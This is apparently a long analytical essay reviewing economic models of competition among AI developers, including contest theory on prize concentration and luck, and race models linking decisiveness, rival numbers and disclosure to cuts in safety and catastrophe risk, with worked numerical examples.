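AI markets resemble the early laser industry if buyers want different models for different jobs, and the colour film industry if they want the same thing from every model. Whether a company drops one model when another improves is a better test of this than how many models it uses. A bank that pays for three models may use each for the work it does best, which means the developers have niches, or it may send each task to whichever model is cheapest that week, which means the models are close substitutes.

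*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes one reason a developer might keep its niche even if a rival's model is somewhat better. AI agents learn their users' preferences and habits and become part of how a company works, so a company that switches loses that personalisation, has to train the new system and disrupts its other software. These obstacles also give an advantage to whichever developer signs up a customer first, so they may weaken competition for existing customers but intensify it for new ones.

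The same paper points to forces that make developers more alike. Many AI systems are adaptations of a small number of underlying models, and the methods for building them have converged. Developers also compete outside their own niches. Google, for example, has many other sources of income but is still trying to catch up with Anthropic in coding. If AI capabilities tend to rise together, a specialist may not stay the best in its field for long.

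### Rushing and waiting when systems share risks

Developers can also be alike in how their systems might fail. Choi and colleagues study how this affects when firms release their systems, using a model with two firms and two periods. Each firm can release its AI system immediately or spend the first period testing it in private. A system is unsafe with probability λ. A safe system earns a firm 1 per period if the firm has the market to itself. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe, for which the firm pays L and then withdraws the system. If one firm releases early and the other follows, the early firm keeps a market share k, where k > 1/2.

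Suppose first that tests always detect an unsafe system. The firms then learn nothing extra from an early release. If releasing an untested system loses money on average, they would do best together by both waiting. But a firm that releases early also gains a head start, worth

δ × (1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ) × (k − ½)

Here δ is the weight of the second period's profits relative to the first's, and ρ is the correlation between the two systems' risks, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The middle part of the formula is the chance that both systems are safe. The head start is useful only in that case, because a rival with an unsafe system cannot compete. When the systems are more alike, a firm with a safe system is more likely to face a rival that also has one, so it gains more from arriving first.

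For example, let λ be 0.55, let L and δ both be 1, and let the early firm keep 90 per cent of the market. A firm that releases an untested system then loses 0.10 on average. If the risks are identical, the head start is worth 0.18, so each firm releases immediately whatever the other does. If the risks are unrelated, the head start is worth only about 0.08, and neither firm would want to release alone. But a firm that expects its rival to release would share the market and bear only half the loss, 0.05, so it releases too. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

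If the early firm kept only 60 per cent of the market, the head start would be worth at most 0.045, and both firms would wait. Niches could help here because a latecomer that can still win customers has less reason to rush.

The opposite problem arises when tests are unreliable. If two systems have identical risks, a firm can learn whether its own is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. Suppose each system has a 62 per cent chance of being unsafe, tests catch 72 per cent of unsafe systems and a firm that releases early keeps 60 per cent of the market, with L and δ still at 1. If one firm releases early, their expected combined profit is 0.14, compared with 0.08 if both wait. But the firm that goes first expects to lose about 0.01, while the other expects to gain 0.15 by watching, so each waits for the other to release first.

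This second outcome reduces the firms' profits but isn't necessarily bad for anyone else. Choi and colleagues find that if the two periods count equally and a catastrophe would do much more damage to society than the firms would have to pay for, society does best when neither firm releases early.

The main model gives only limited support to the case for niches. It leaves out product differences, price competition and safety spending, and it assumes that withdrawing an unsafe system ends the harm. Its correlation measures shared risks, not shared customers. Two developers could build their models the same way and sell them to different industries, or build them differently and compete for the same buyers. A race for one decisive capability could increase both shared risks and rivalry if developers copied one another's methods to reach it and latecomers were left with little of the market.

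## The case that concentrated prizes can weaken a race

If the total prize stays the same, giving more of it to the winner leaves less for the runner-up, so firms have more reason to compete for first place but less reason to compete for second. The added effort to finish first doesn't always make up for the lost effort to finish second, so a winner-take-all race can be weaker than one in which several firms share the prize.

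### Why unequal prizes can lower effort

In the calculations so far, effort and spending were the same. They differ when each additional unit of research costs more than the last. From here on, effort means the amount of research a firm does, and spending means what it pays for that research.

Fang and colleagues study identical firms with rising costs of this kind. Luck plays no part, so the firm that does the most research comes first. As in Hillman and Samet's auction, the firms choose their effort at random and break even on average. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) explains why unequal prizes lower effort in this setting.

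Suppose three firms compete for a total of 90 billion dollars, last place gets nothing, and x units of research cost x² billion dollars. Each firm then wins and spends 30 billion dollars on average, regardless of how the money is split between first and second place.

Effort varies less when the top two places share the prize money equally. If the winner takes everything, a firm is equally likely to do any amount of research from 0 to about 9.5 units. If first and second place get 45 billion each, no firm does more than 6.7 units, because that much research would cost as much as the prize, and a firm usually does more than half that amount of research.

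Uneven effort wastes money when each extra unit of research costs more than the last. Two projects of 5 units cost 25 billion each, or 50 billion together, while a project of 2 units and another of 8 produce the same total for 68 billion. Effort is more uneven when the winner takes all, so the same average spending of 30 billion buys 4.7 units of research per firm, compared with 5.3 when the top two share the prize, and the race slows by about a tenth.

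The comparison depends on last place getting nothing in both cases. If three developers each have their own niche, even the weakest earns something. If the prizes are 40, 30 and 20 billion, for example, each firm is sure of 20 billion and competes only for the extra 30 billion that goes to the top two. Average spending is then 10 billion per firm, and average effort is only 3 units. Moving to winner-take-all raises effort to 4.7.

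So the result supports the case for a weaker race only if a decisive capability takes money mainly from the runner-up. If it also destroys the niches that kept the last firm in business, effort can rise. In a two-firm race, the runner-up is also last, so taking money from it always makes both firms try harder.

*Optimal Contest Design*, by Letina, Liu and Netzer, considers an organiser who wants as much effort as possible and can choose both the prizes and how decisive the contest is. It finds that the best contest has the least concentrated prizes and an intermediate level of decisiveness. A decisive capability would move the AI race away from that design by concentrating the prize, and perhaps also by making a small lead count for too much.

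Rising costs reasonably describe AI development so far. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the errors of small language models of different sizes fell roughly as a power of the computing used to train them. On such a curve, each equal improvement takes more computing than the one before.

Automated research could reverse this. If better AI makes the next improvement easier, a winner-take-all prize produces more effort than a shared one. But the reversal might not last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that AI is likely to help with some parts of training more than others, which would produce "growth spurts" that stall when the remaining parts hold progress back. For example, if the code that runs a model on its chips is 50 per cent efficient, AI can at most double that efficiency. Research might get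 easier during a spurt and harder again afterwards, and the effect of a concentrated prize could change with it.

The firms in this model also know exactly what research costs their rivals, whereas AI developers don't. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers' own technologies create differences of up to 61-fold in the computing needed to reach a given capability. Baranski and Goel show that when costs rise in proportion to effort, dividing the prize differently has no effect on average effort if firms know each other's costs. If firms are even slightly unsure of those costs, moving money to first place always raises average effort. When costs rise steeply, moving money to first place can still reduce effort, but secrecy about costs makes the case that concentrated prizes weaken a race less secure.

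### What kind of luck decides the race

Luck can overturn the result even if research gets steadily more expensive. Drugov and Ryvkin's model also assumes rising costs, but a firm's performance is its effort plus a random amount. Equal firms make equal efforts, so luck alone decides their order. A little extra effort improves a firm's rank only when a rival is close enough to overtake.

If extreme luck is rare, the best results tend to be close together, so a little more effort could win the race. A winner-take-all prize then gives firms the strongest reason to work harder. If extreme luck is common, the winner is often too far ahead for anyone to have caught it by working slightly harder. The firms behind it are closer together, so a prize for second place motivates them more than a winner-take-all prize does.

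Concentrating the prize can substantially raise or lower the return to effort, depending on how luck is distributed. Suppose three firms compete and luck is equally likely to fall anywhere between two limits. An extra unit of effort then brings in twice as much expected prize money under winner-take-all as it does when the top two share equally. If luck instead follows a power law in which the chance of exceeding a given level halves when that level doubles, the extra unit brings in 50 per cent more when the top two share than under winner-take-all.

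Drugov and Ryvkin point out that the ratio-form contest corresponds to a type of luck in which extremes are rare. The calculations that predict a more intense race therefore assume the conditions in which winner-take-all prizes work best.

But with four firms or fewer, a winner-take-all prize still produces the most effort if good and bad luck are symmetrical, even when extreme luck is common. Sharing the prize can produce more effort only if extreme good luck is more common than equally extreme bad luck. AI research may well meet this condition, because a failed experiment wastes a limited amount of computing while a successful one can improve every later model.

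At first sight, a few advances account for most of the progress in AI methods. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency, measured against the LSTM, an older type of language model. Switching from LSTMs to transformers, the design behind today's language models, accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for a further factor of 3.7. Together these two advances make up 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other changes they tested individually reduced the computing needed by less than half.

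However, luck affects a contest only if it helps some competitors more than others. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, so other developers could adopt it. Its advantage also grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance in the experiments to 29-fold at a higher one. That helped the developers with the most computing power, which firms buy rather than get by luck.

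The 61-fold differences between developers are closer to what the model requires. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* also finds large variation among models from the same developer, which is consistent with training having uncertain results. But some of this variation may come from skill or specialisation, and we can't infer from the largest difference how often large differences occur. We therefore don't know which kind of luck decides the AI race. A developer that discovered something as important as the transformer and kept it secret would be a clear example of extreme luck.

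### When one firm falls behind

The discouragement effect concerns unequal competitors. Take two firms competing for 90 billion dollars in the ratio form with r at 1. Each unit of research costs one firm c₁ billion and the other c₂ billion. As with equal firms, the last unit must just pay for itself:

90 × x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)² = c₁

90 × x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)² = c₂

Adding the two equations gives the total research:

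x₁ + x₂ = 90 / (c₁ + c₂)

If both firms have costs of 1, they do 45 units between them and spend 45 billion. If one firm's cost is 3, the total falls to 22.5 units. The weaker firm does only 5.6 and wins a quarter of the time. The usual explanation is that the weaker firm gets discouraged, which lets the stronger one ease off too.

In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) object that such comparisons often mix up two changes. Raising one firm's cost from 1 to 3 makes the firms unequal, but it also makes research more expensive on average. If both firms had costs of 2, they would be equal and would still do only 22.5 units of research.

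| Cost per unit, firm A and firm B | Research by A | Research by B | Total research | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 45 | 45 billion |
| 1 and 3 | 16.9 | 5.6 | 22.5 | 33.75 billion |
| 2 and 2 | 11.25 | 11.25 | 22.5 | 45 billion |
| 1/3 and 1 | 50.6 | 16.9 | 67.5 | 33.75 billion |

In this model, inequality always reduces spending but doesn't always reduce research. In other standard models, Drugov and Ryvkin find that inequality can raise or lower total effort, often depending on the definition of inequality. In the sports studies they review, a star's presence seems to have made golfers and chess players do worse but sprinters and swimmers do better.

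The last row of the table is the closest to automated AI research, which would make the leader's research cheaper rather than making its rival's more expensive. If A's cost per unit of research falls to a third, B is discouraged and cuts its research by a quarter. Total spending also falls by a quarter, but A more than doubles its research, so total research rises by half. Anyone judging this race by the companies' budgets would think it was slowing down when AI was advancing faster.

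Discouragement is also weak when firms are closely matched. If B's cost is 1.1 instead of 1, total spending falls only from 45 billion to 44.9 billion. The effect would matter for today's leading developers only if one of them pulled far ahead.

Even then, a trailing developer might continue. Drugov and Ryvkin mention models of multi-stage races in which a competitor that falls behind gives up completely because winning the next stage would only bring it level. This happens when the stages carry no prizes of their own, but AI developers can earn money from each new model, which gives them a reason to stay in the race.

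### When weaker teams stay out

Some weaker competitors may never enter. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, model a winner-take-all race in which a team that invests x against a rival's y succeeds with probability

a × x / (b + x + y)

Here a is the highest chance of success the team could reach, and b measures how difficult the research is. Each team wants the greatest chance of success it can get without expecting to lose money.

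Suppose the prize is 90 billion dollars, b is 5 billion, and a is 0.5 for the stronger team and 0.4 for the weaker one. The stronger team keeps investing until it only breaks even, at 40 billion. Against that much investment, the weaker team would lose money on average whatever it spent, so it stays out.

A race with one entrant can therefore still be intense. If the stronger team wanted to maximise its profit instead, it would invest only 10 billion when alone. That would be low enough for the weaker team to enter and invest 23.8 billion, while the stronger team cut its own investment to 7.2 billion. Total investment would be 31 billion instead of 40 billion, even with two competitors in the race.

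Naudé and Dimitri also find that a second prize increases investment. In their example, the stronger team invests 55 billion instead of 40 billion if it also has up to a 50 per cent chance of ending up with a lesser system worth 30 billion. But this prize is added to the original 90 billion, so the example does not show what would happen if the winner had to share.

The model fits the current race poorly. In the model, even a slightly weaker team stays out, yet Google has not given up on coding. The result is more relevant to a later stage, when competing might cost so much that only one developer could expect to break even.

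### Gambling on first place

So far, the firms have chosen only how much research to do, but they can also choose how risky it is. Kim and colleagues give the example of the Rainhill Trials of 1829, which a British railway company held to find the best locomotive. One entrant, Cycloped, was fairly predictable because a horse powered it. Another, Novelty, had a new design that could have been extremely powerful or failed spectacularly. The winner was Rocket, a steam locomotive that combined several recent innovations.

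Kim and colleagues model firms that choose both their effort and the riskiness of their results. With rising costs, a winner-take-all prize then no longer lowers effort. A firm that wants a chance of an outstanding result can keep its research steady and gamble on an unusual design, which costs less than varying the amount of research.

In the example with three firms and costs of x² billion, each firm now does 3.9 units of research however the top two divide the prize, so concentrating the prize doesn't slow the race. But it does make each firm's payoff less predictable. When the winner takes all, the payoff ranges from zero to three times the average, compared with a maximum of one and a half times the average when the top two share the prize equally.

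*Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) tested this behaviour in a laboratory. Participants used a graphical tool to set the probability of each level of performance, while their average performance stayed fixed. When rewards rose more steeply towards the top, participants chose a wider spread of results, with many poor ones and a few very good ones. Adding competitors without adding prizes for winners had the same effect.

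Evidence from real competitions suggests that discouragement and risk-taking can occur together. *Creativity Under Fire* (Gross, 2018) studied commercial logo design contests. More competition led designers to try original, untested ideas instead of adjusting their earlier work, but heavy competition made them stop investing altogether.

In the theory that accompanies their experiment, Fang, Ke and colleagues find that taking money from the winner to support the worst performer can encourage risk-taking, because a failed gamble then costs less. A developer with a secure niche might likewise feel freer to try something reckless elsewhere.

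A race could therefore become both less intense and more dangerous, but only if the gambles that might win it can also cause harm. In these models, a failed gamble hurts only the firm that took it. That is realistic when an unusual training method produces a useless model, but not when a developer skips safety tests to save time and releases a model that behaves dangerously. Trailing developers may be especially tempted to skip tests. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead.

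Kim and colleagues assume that taking or avoiding risk costs nothing in itself. If taking risks costs extra, winner-take-all again produces the least effort when research costs rise, but if avoiding risks costs extra, it produces the most. AI developers often have to pay to avoid risk, because safety testing takes computing power and staff time. A more concentrated prize could then lead them to do more research and take more risks with it.

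## Whether a more decisive race leaves less for safety

In the catastrophe models so far, competitors choose only whether to move early or wait. In other models, they choose a level of safety, and more safety lowers their chance of winning. The same precautions lower that chance more in a more decisive race, which should lead competitors to take fewer of them. The models mostly support this prediction, but the effect depends heavily on how close the competitors are and on what the loser still gets.

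### Safety as a handicap

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which varies at random between 0 and an upper limit μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score always wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the team's safety level.

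A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − η if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where η is the enmity between the teams. If η is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if η is 1, losing to a team that builds a safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, 1.0 for the leader and 0.7 for the runner-up, with η at 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, and winning would then be worth less than 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.6, which is 0.3, so the runner-up has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose any more safety than this, the runner-up would. In general, a leader that is ahead by Δ chooses a safety of

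s = Δ / η

or complete safety if the lead is larger than η. In the example, the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. With a lead of 0.1 it would be 80 per cent, and with no lead disaster would be certain.

The upper limit on capability, μ, measures how much capability counts compared with cutting corners. For two teams with η at 1 that know each other's capabilities, the average risk is 67 per cent when μ is 1. It falls to 42 per cent when μ is 2, because large leads are then more common.

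Enmity has much the same effect as prize concentration, because a runner-up that still does well has less reason to mind losing. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) used the model to study a proposal in which developers promise to give part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. The losers also value those causes at least somewhat, so the gap between winning and losing shrinks.

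With a lead of 0.3 and η at 0.8, for example, the leader's safety is 0.375. If the winner gives away half its profits, and firms regard money going to good causes as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity falls to 0.5 and the leader's safety rises to 0.6. The firm with the highest score is still certain to win, so sharing the prize makes the race safer without making it less decisive.

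### When the weaker side can still win

Armstrong's model fixes decisiveness at its maximum, while *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) lets it vary. The paper models two countries racing for a dangerous military technology, but the mathematics would be the same for two companies. Each side's score is again its capability minus its safety. Each side's chance of winning follows Hirshleifer's difference form, with scores in place of spending and m as the measure of decisiveness. As m grows without limit, the side with the higher score becomes certain to win, which gives Armstrong's model.

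The effect of m is easiest to calculate for two equally capable sides. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by m/4 times that amount, and winning instead of losing is worth η × s. But half the time it would have won anyway, and it then wins with a less safe system. The gain and the loss balance when m × η × s / 4 = 1/2, so each side chooses

s = 2 / (m × η)

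or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Doubling the decisiveness therefore halves the safety, unless both sides had a margin to spare. Doubling the enmity does exactly the same.

The table gives the chance of disaster when η is 1 and both sides know each other's capabilities. In the last column, one side's capability is 0.5 higher than the other's.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 ahead | Disaster risk, equal sides | Disaster risk, one side well ahead |
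|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 8% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% | 39% |
| 10 | 73% | 80% | 58% |
| 40 | 98% | 95% | 57% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 50% |

When the two sides are equal, risk keeps rising as the race becomes more decisive, until they have no safety left to cut. When one side is well ahead, risk rises steeply and then falls slightly. In a very decisive race, the weaker side cuts nearly all its safety, but it hardly ever wins, so its recklessness adds less to the risk.

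Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that if the two sides don't know each other's capabilities, risk always rises with decisiveness, except where the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they proved only that an extremely decisive race is more dangerous than one that is almost pure luck. In their simulations of this case, risk rose sharply with decisiveness (m), then fell slightly above m = 20.

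A decisive capability would therefore be most dangerous while the leading developers are close together. If automated research quickly put one developer far ahead, the race could be very decisive yet somewhat safer than a close race with the same rules. Even so, half of such races in the example would end in disaster.

These figures assume that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. In AI, several developers test and release powerful systems, any of which might cause harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues also studied races in which the loser's safety counts. If both sides' precautions matter equally in the example, each side's precautions do only half as much to prevent a disaster, so equal sides choose half as much safety. With m at 4, their safety drops from 0.5 to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

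### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities. With two teams, η at 1 and capabilities of up to 2, there is no risk if neither team knows its own capability or the other's. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if both capabilities are public.

The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues gives more mixed results, because the effect of making capabilities public depends on how close the competitors are. They compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead if they learn they are close. When capabilities are secret, a weak competitor takes more risk because it expects to be behind, even if its rival is just as weak.

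Secrecy is safer in a very decisive race, where the danger comes mainly from close rivals, but openness is safer in a less decisive one, where even close rivals gain little by cutting corners. In the main simulation, with η at 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, secret and open races are equally dangerous when m is about 6.

This complicates the case for making developers disclose their progress on automated research. Disclosure could calm a race in which a trailing developer still has a fair chance of winning. But if a slight lead in automated research would decide the race, disclosure could instead show two developers that they are level and push both to cut safety. We can't use the model to determine which case applies, because nobody has measured m for AI. The model also leaves out other effects of disclosure, such as letting outsiders check that a system is safe.

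### More rivals for one prize

A decisive capability can also increase the number of direct rivals by merging niches. In Armstrong's model, when no team knows any team's capability, each team's safety is μ / (η × n), where n is the number of teams. With μ and η at 1, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams, 67 per cent for three and 80 per cent for five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance of what they call doom. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

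They also identify a critical market size above which firms expect to lose from achieving AGI but race anyway, as in Tan's "suicide region". In smaller markets, firms expect to gain. Dziuda gives the same reason for racing at a loss, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work.

The effect of giving each firm more resources also depends on whether the market exceeds the critical size. More resources always bring AGI closer. They can still reduce the risk when there are few firms, because each firm can spend more on safety as well as speed, but they make the race more dangerous in a crowded market.

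In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. In the model, each player chooses how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and more dangerous, and the loosest restrictions any player chooses determine the risk for everyone. The chance of winning follows the ratio form, with the power of each player's technology in place of spending.

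In his numerical example, winning is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost. If the players settle on the safest equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is

1 / (1 + N² × (1 + 0.1/N) / (0.1 × r × (N − 1)))

for N players and decisiveness r.

| Number of players | Catastrophe risk with r at 3 | Catastrophe risk with r at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6% | 39% |
| 10 | 3% | 21% |

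As in the other models, decisiveness makes the race more dangerous. Above some level of decisiveness (r), which depends on the example, no player holds back at all, even if winning is worth very little compared with survival. The danger is greatest with two players. With more players, slightly relaxing safety is less likely to decide who wins, but a player still loses its own life in a catastrophe.

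So the models' results agree about decisiveness but not about the number of competitors. The effect of merging niches depends on how each developer's carelessness adds to the total danger. Gan compares two assumptions about this in a model that also measures the race in months.

### What it takes to accept a month's delay

In the racing version of Gan's model, three laboratories follow the path from automated engineering to superhuman research. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

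A year of safety research cuts the danger of every later stage of development by almost two-thirds. Delay is worthwhile only if this reduction outweighs the risk from longer exposure to models that are already dangerous.

Gan measures danger as a hazard that accumulates over time. A total hazard of H corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a hazard of 1.39 means a probability of 75 per cent. He defines the value of a month, V, as the reduction in total hazard when every laboratory delays by one more month. A V of 1 per cent means a reduction of 0.01.

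For example, suppose each of the three laboratories has a business worth $30 billion that it keeps whoever wins, and the winner also gets a $90 billion prize. When the laboratories are level, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize, so its expected total is $60 billion if there is no catastrophe.

Gan's contest sensitivity, κ, is 0.075 per month. If one laboratory arrived a month later while the others kept to their dates, its chance of winning would fall by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. That would cost it 1.5 billion dollars, or 2.5 per cent of the 60 billion. Gan also assumes that laboratories discount future money by 0.25 per cent a month, so the delay would cost 2.75 per cent altogether.

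In return, the laboratory gets only a third of V, because the other two haven't slowed down. It accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75 per cent, so V must be at least 8.25 per cent.

The same steps work for any number of laboratories, N, and any discount rate, r. (In this model r is the discount rate, not the decisiveness.) Let π be the prize's share of the whole industry's value, which is 90 out of 180 billion in the example, or one half. A laboratory accepts a month's delay if

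V / N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π / N

and multiplying by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. With his numbers it is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 per cent a month.

Under a common rule, all the laboratories slow down together, so no laboratory's chance of winning changes. The industry gets the whole of V, so the hurdle is just r, or 0.25 per cent a month.

If the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, racing laboratories accept another month's delay only if a delay by all of them would cut that chance to about 73 per cent or lower. Under a common rule, they would accept a month's delay for a cut of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

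### Changing the decisiveness and the prize

In the baseline, racing laboratories use half their computing power for capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan then changes κ while keeping the technology the same.

| Case | Hurdle, % a month | Computing spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, twice the decisiveness | 15.8 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
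| Race, baseline | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Race, half the decisiveness | 4.5 | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| No contest over arrival dates | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

In the baseline, a year's lead gives a 55 per cent chance of winning. Halving the decisiveness lowers that chance to 44 per cent, and doubling it raises the chance to 75 per cent. So none of the three races in the table is winner-take-all, but the risk differs greatly between them.

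The risk changes mainly with how much time safety researchers have. By the end of an 18-month race, their work has cut the danger to 21 per cent of what it would otherwise have been. In 29.4 months they cut it to 8 per cent, and in 14.6 months only to 28 per cent. In the baseline, three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the progress, so what they learn before then is especially valuable.

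Halving the decisiveness lowers the risk by 26 percentage points, but doubling it adds only 6. In the baseline, laboratories are already going fast, and going from 50 to 95 per cent research saves them less than four months. If today's race is like the baseline, most of the risk from decisiveness is already present. A new decisive capability would add much more risk if today's race is closer to the calmer one in the third row.

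Halving the prize share π has the same effect as halving the decisiveness κ, because the two appear in the hurdle only as a product. If the winner's prize were 45 billion dollars instead of 90, and each laboratory's secure business were worth 45 billion instead of 30, the industry would still be worth 180 billion, but π would fall from a half to a quarter. The hurdle would be 4.5 per cent a month, as if κ had been halved. Laboratories would spend about 8 per cent of their computing on research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 per cent.

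This strengthens the case for niches. Secure income for the losers can offset a rise in decisiveness, and a decisive capability is worse if it also destroys the niches. Doubling both κ and π from half their baseline values raises the contest's part of the hurdle fourfold, from 1.9 to 7.5 per cent a month. The prize and the decisiveness are also multiplied together in the contest formula for equal competitors, as are η and m in the race between two equal countries.

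In Gan's model, the risk also rises with the number of laboratories, from 53 per cent with two to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. He keeps the prize and each laboratory's business and computing power the same as he adds competitors. He assumes here that each laboratory carries a smaller share of the industry's danger as more join, so each has less reason to slow down.

If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the contest's part of the hurdle peaks at three laboratories and falls slightly after that. Each may then race less hard as more join, as in Polborn's model. But the total risk rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one laboratory to five, because there are more laboratories that could cause a catastrophe. In Polborn's model, an extra player adds no danger unless it is more reckless than everyone else. That seems too optimistic for AI because two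 developers' systems could fail in different ways.

### How much of the risk comes from the contest

Risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under a common rule. Ending the contest over arrival dates removes 63 of those points, or 91 per cent of the gap. Gan warns that this share depends on the order in which he removes the causes.

The other cause is that each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates. If it counted all of it but still competed for the prize, its hurdle would be 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75 per cent a month. It would use 3.1 per cent of its computing for research, and the risk would be 33 per cent. Ending the contest after that would lower the risk to the common rule's 6 per cent, closing only 39 per cent of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, ending the contest closes 65 per cent of the gap.

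The results differ so much because the two causes reinforce each other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger will take a given risk for a third of the reward it would otherwise require, so competition for a prize gives it three times as much incentive to take that risk.

The contest's large share also follows partly from an assumption. Gan assumed, rather than observed, that laboratories in such a race would devote 50 per cent of their computing power to research, and he chose κ so that the model would reproduce that figure. At that speed the value of a month is 8.3 per cent. Impatience and the neglected danger account for only 0.75 percentage points of this, and the model attributes the rest to the contest because it includes no other reason to hurry. Real developers may have other reasons, such as a wish to cure diseases or fear of a foreign rival, and each would reduce the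 contest's share.

The estimate of κ itself is less fragile than this suggests. It would be 0.061 if laboratories spent 25 per cent of their computing on research and 0.082 if they spent 75 per cent. But the research share determines only the product of κ and the prize share, π. Gan set π at one half, and a smaller prize with a more decisive contest would fit equally well.

The 18 months and the 75 per cent also come from judgments the AI Futures Project made in a worked example of how to regulate AI. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, the racing hurdle drops from 8.3 to 1.7 per cent a month. The gap is then much smaller, and the contest accounts for 44 per cent of it, averaged over the two orders.

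If the risk from a full-speed race is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed speed, because laboratories would race at least that fast even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, although these estimates are not specific to a full-speed race. If the risk from such a race is that low, the model implies that decisiveness has little effect on how fast developers go.

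Gan's model can't show whether a more decisive race makes laboratories devote a smaller share of their computing power to safety, because it fixes that share at 5 per cent. In Armstrong's model and its successors, competitors take fewer precautions as the race gets more decisive, whereas in Gan's they lose time instead. A more decisive race could well do both, which would make it more dangerous than Gan's figures imply. However, Gan can't simply let laboratories choose their safety share, because computing power spent on customers earns nothing in the model, so they would move all of it to safety.

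Leaving out customer revenue also explains why laboratories in the most decisive race serve no customers, with 95 per cent of their computing power in research and 5 per cent in safety. Real developers need revenue to pay for their data centres, and they keep a niche only while they serve its customers. In the model, niches enter only through π, and a laboratory keeps its niche however little it serves customers. If a developer had to supply customers with computing power to protect its niche, it would have less left for the race, though the revenue could pay for more computing power later.

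### What the models leave out

All these models assume that a catastrophe hurts the winner as badly as anyone else. This gives competitors a strong reason to be careful, yet they still cut safety. The assumption is too optimistic for smaller disasters. A developer whose model helps criminals steal from banks bears only part of the loss, so it has even less reason to give up a lead for safety.

Another assumption in the models is that safety work reduces speed or power. But some safety work may improve a product, since companies are more likely to trust an AI agent that reliably follows instructions. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a model by Stafford and co-authors in which safety and research progress complement each other. If this were true of most safety work, developers in a more decisive race might do more of it. Such a benefit is more plausible for work on reliability than for a six-month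 test of whether an AI is hiding its intentions, which produces nothing to sell and gives rivals time to catch up.

In the model, competitors also make their main choice only once, so none can slow down on condition that a rival does the same. Fudenberg and Koh, whose work Gan discusses, allow for such conditional slowdowns and find that these are harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

Finally, most of the models leave out the discouragement effect. A weak team in Armstrong's model competes for free, so giving up saves it no money, and cutting safety is its only way to improve its chances. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that staying out might be the best choice if competitors had to pay for their research. AI developers do have to pay, and a decisive capability could persuade the weaker ones to stop. The leader would then lose the rivals that give it a reason to cut corners.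 In Armstrong's model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety.

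## How people and firms have behaved in such races

Models of races assume that competitors calculate well and care only about money and survival. Experiments can test these assumptions by controlling the prize and the rules, but the stakes are small. Past races among scientists and companies had much higher stakes, but it is harder to tell what caused the competitors' behaviour.

### Changing the rules of a contest

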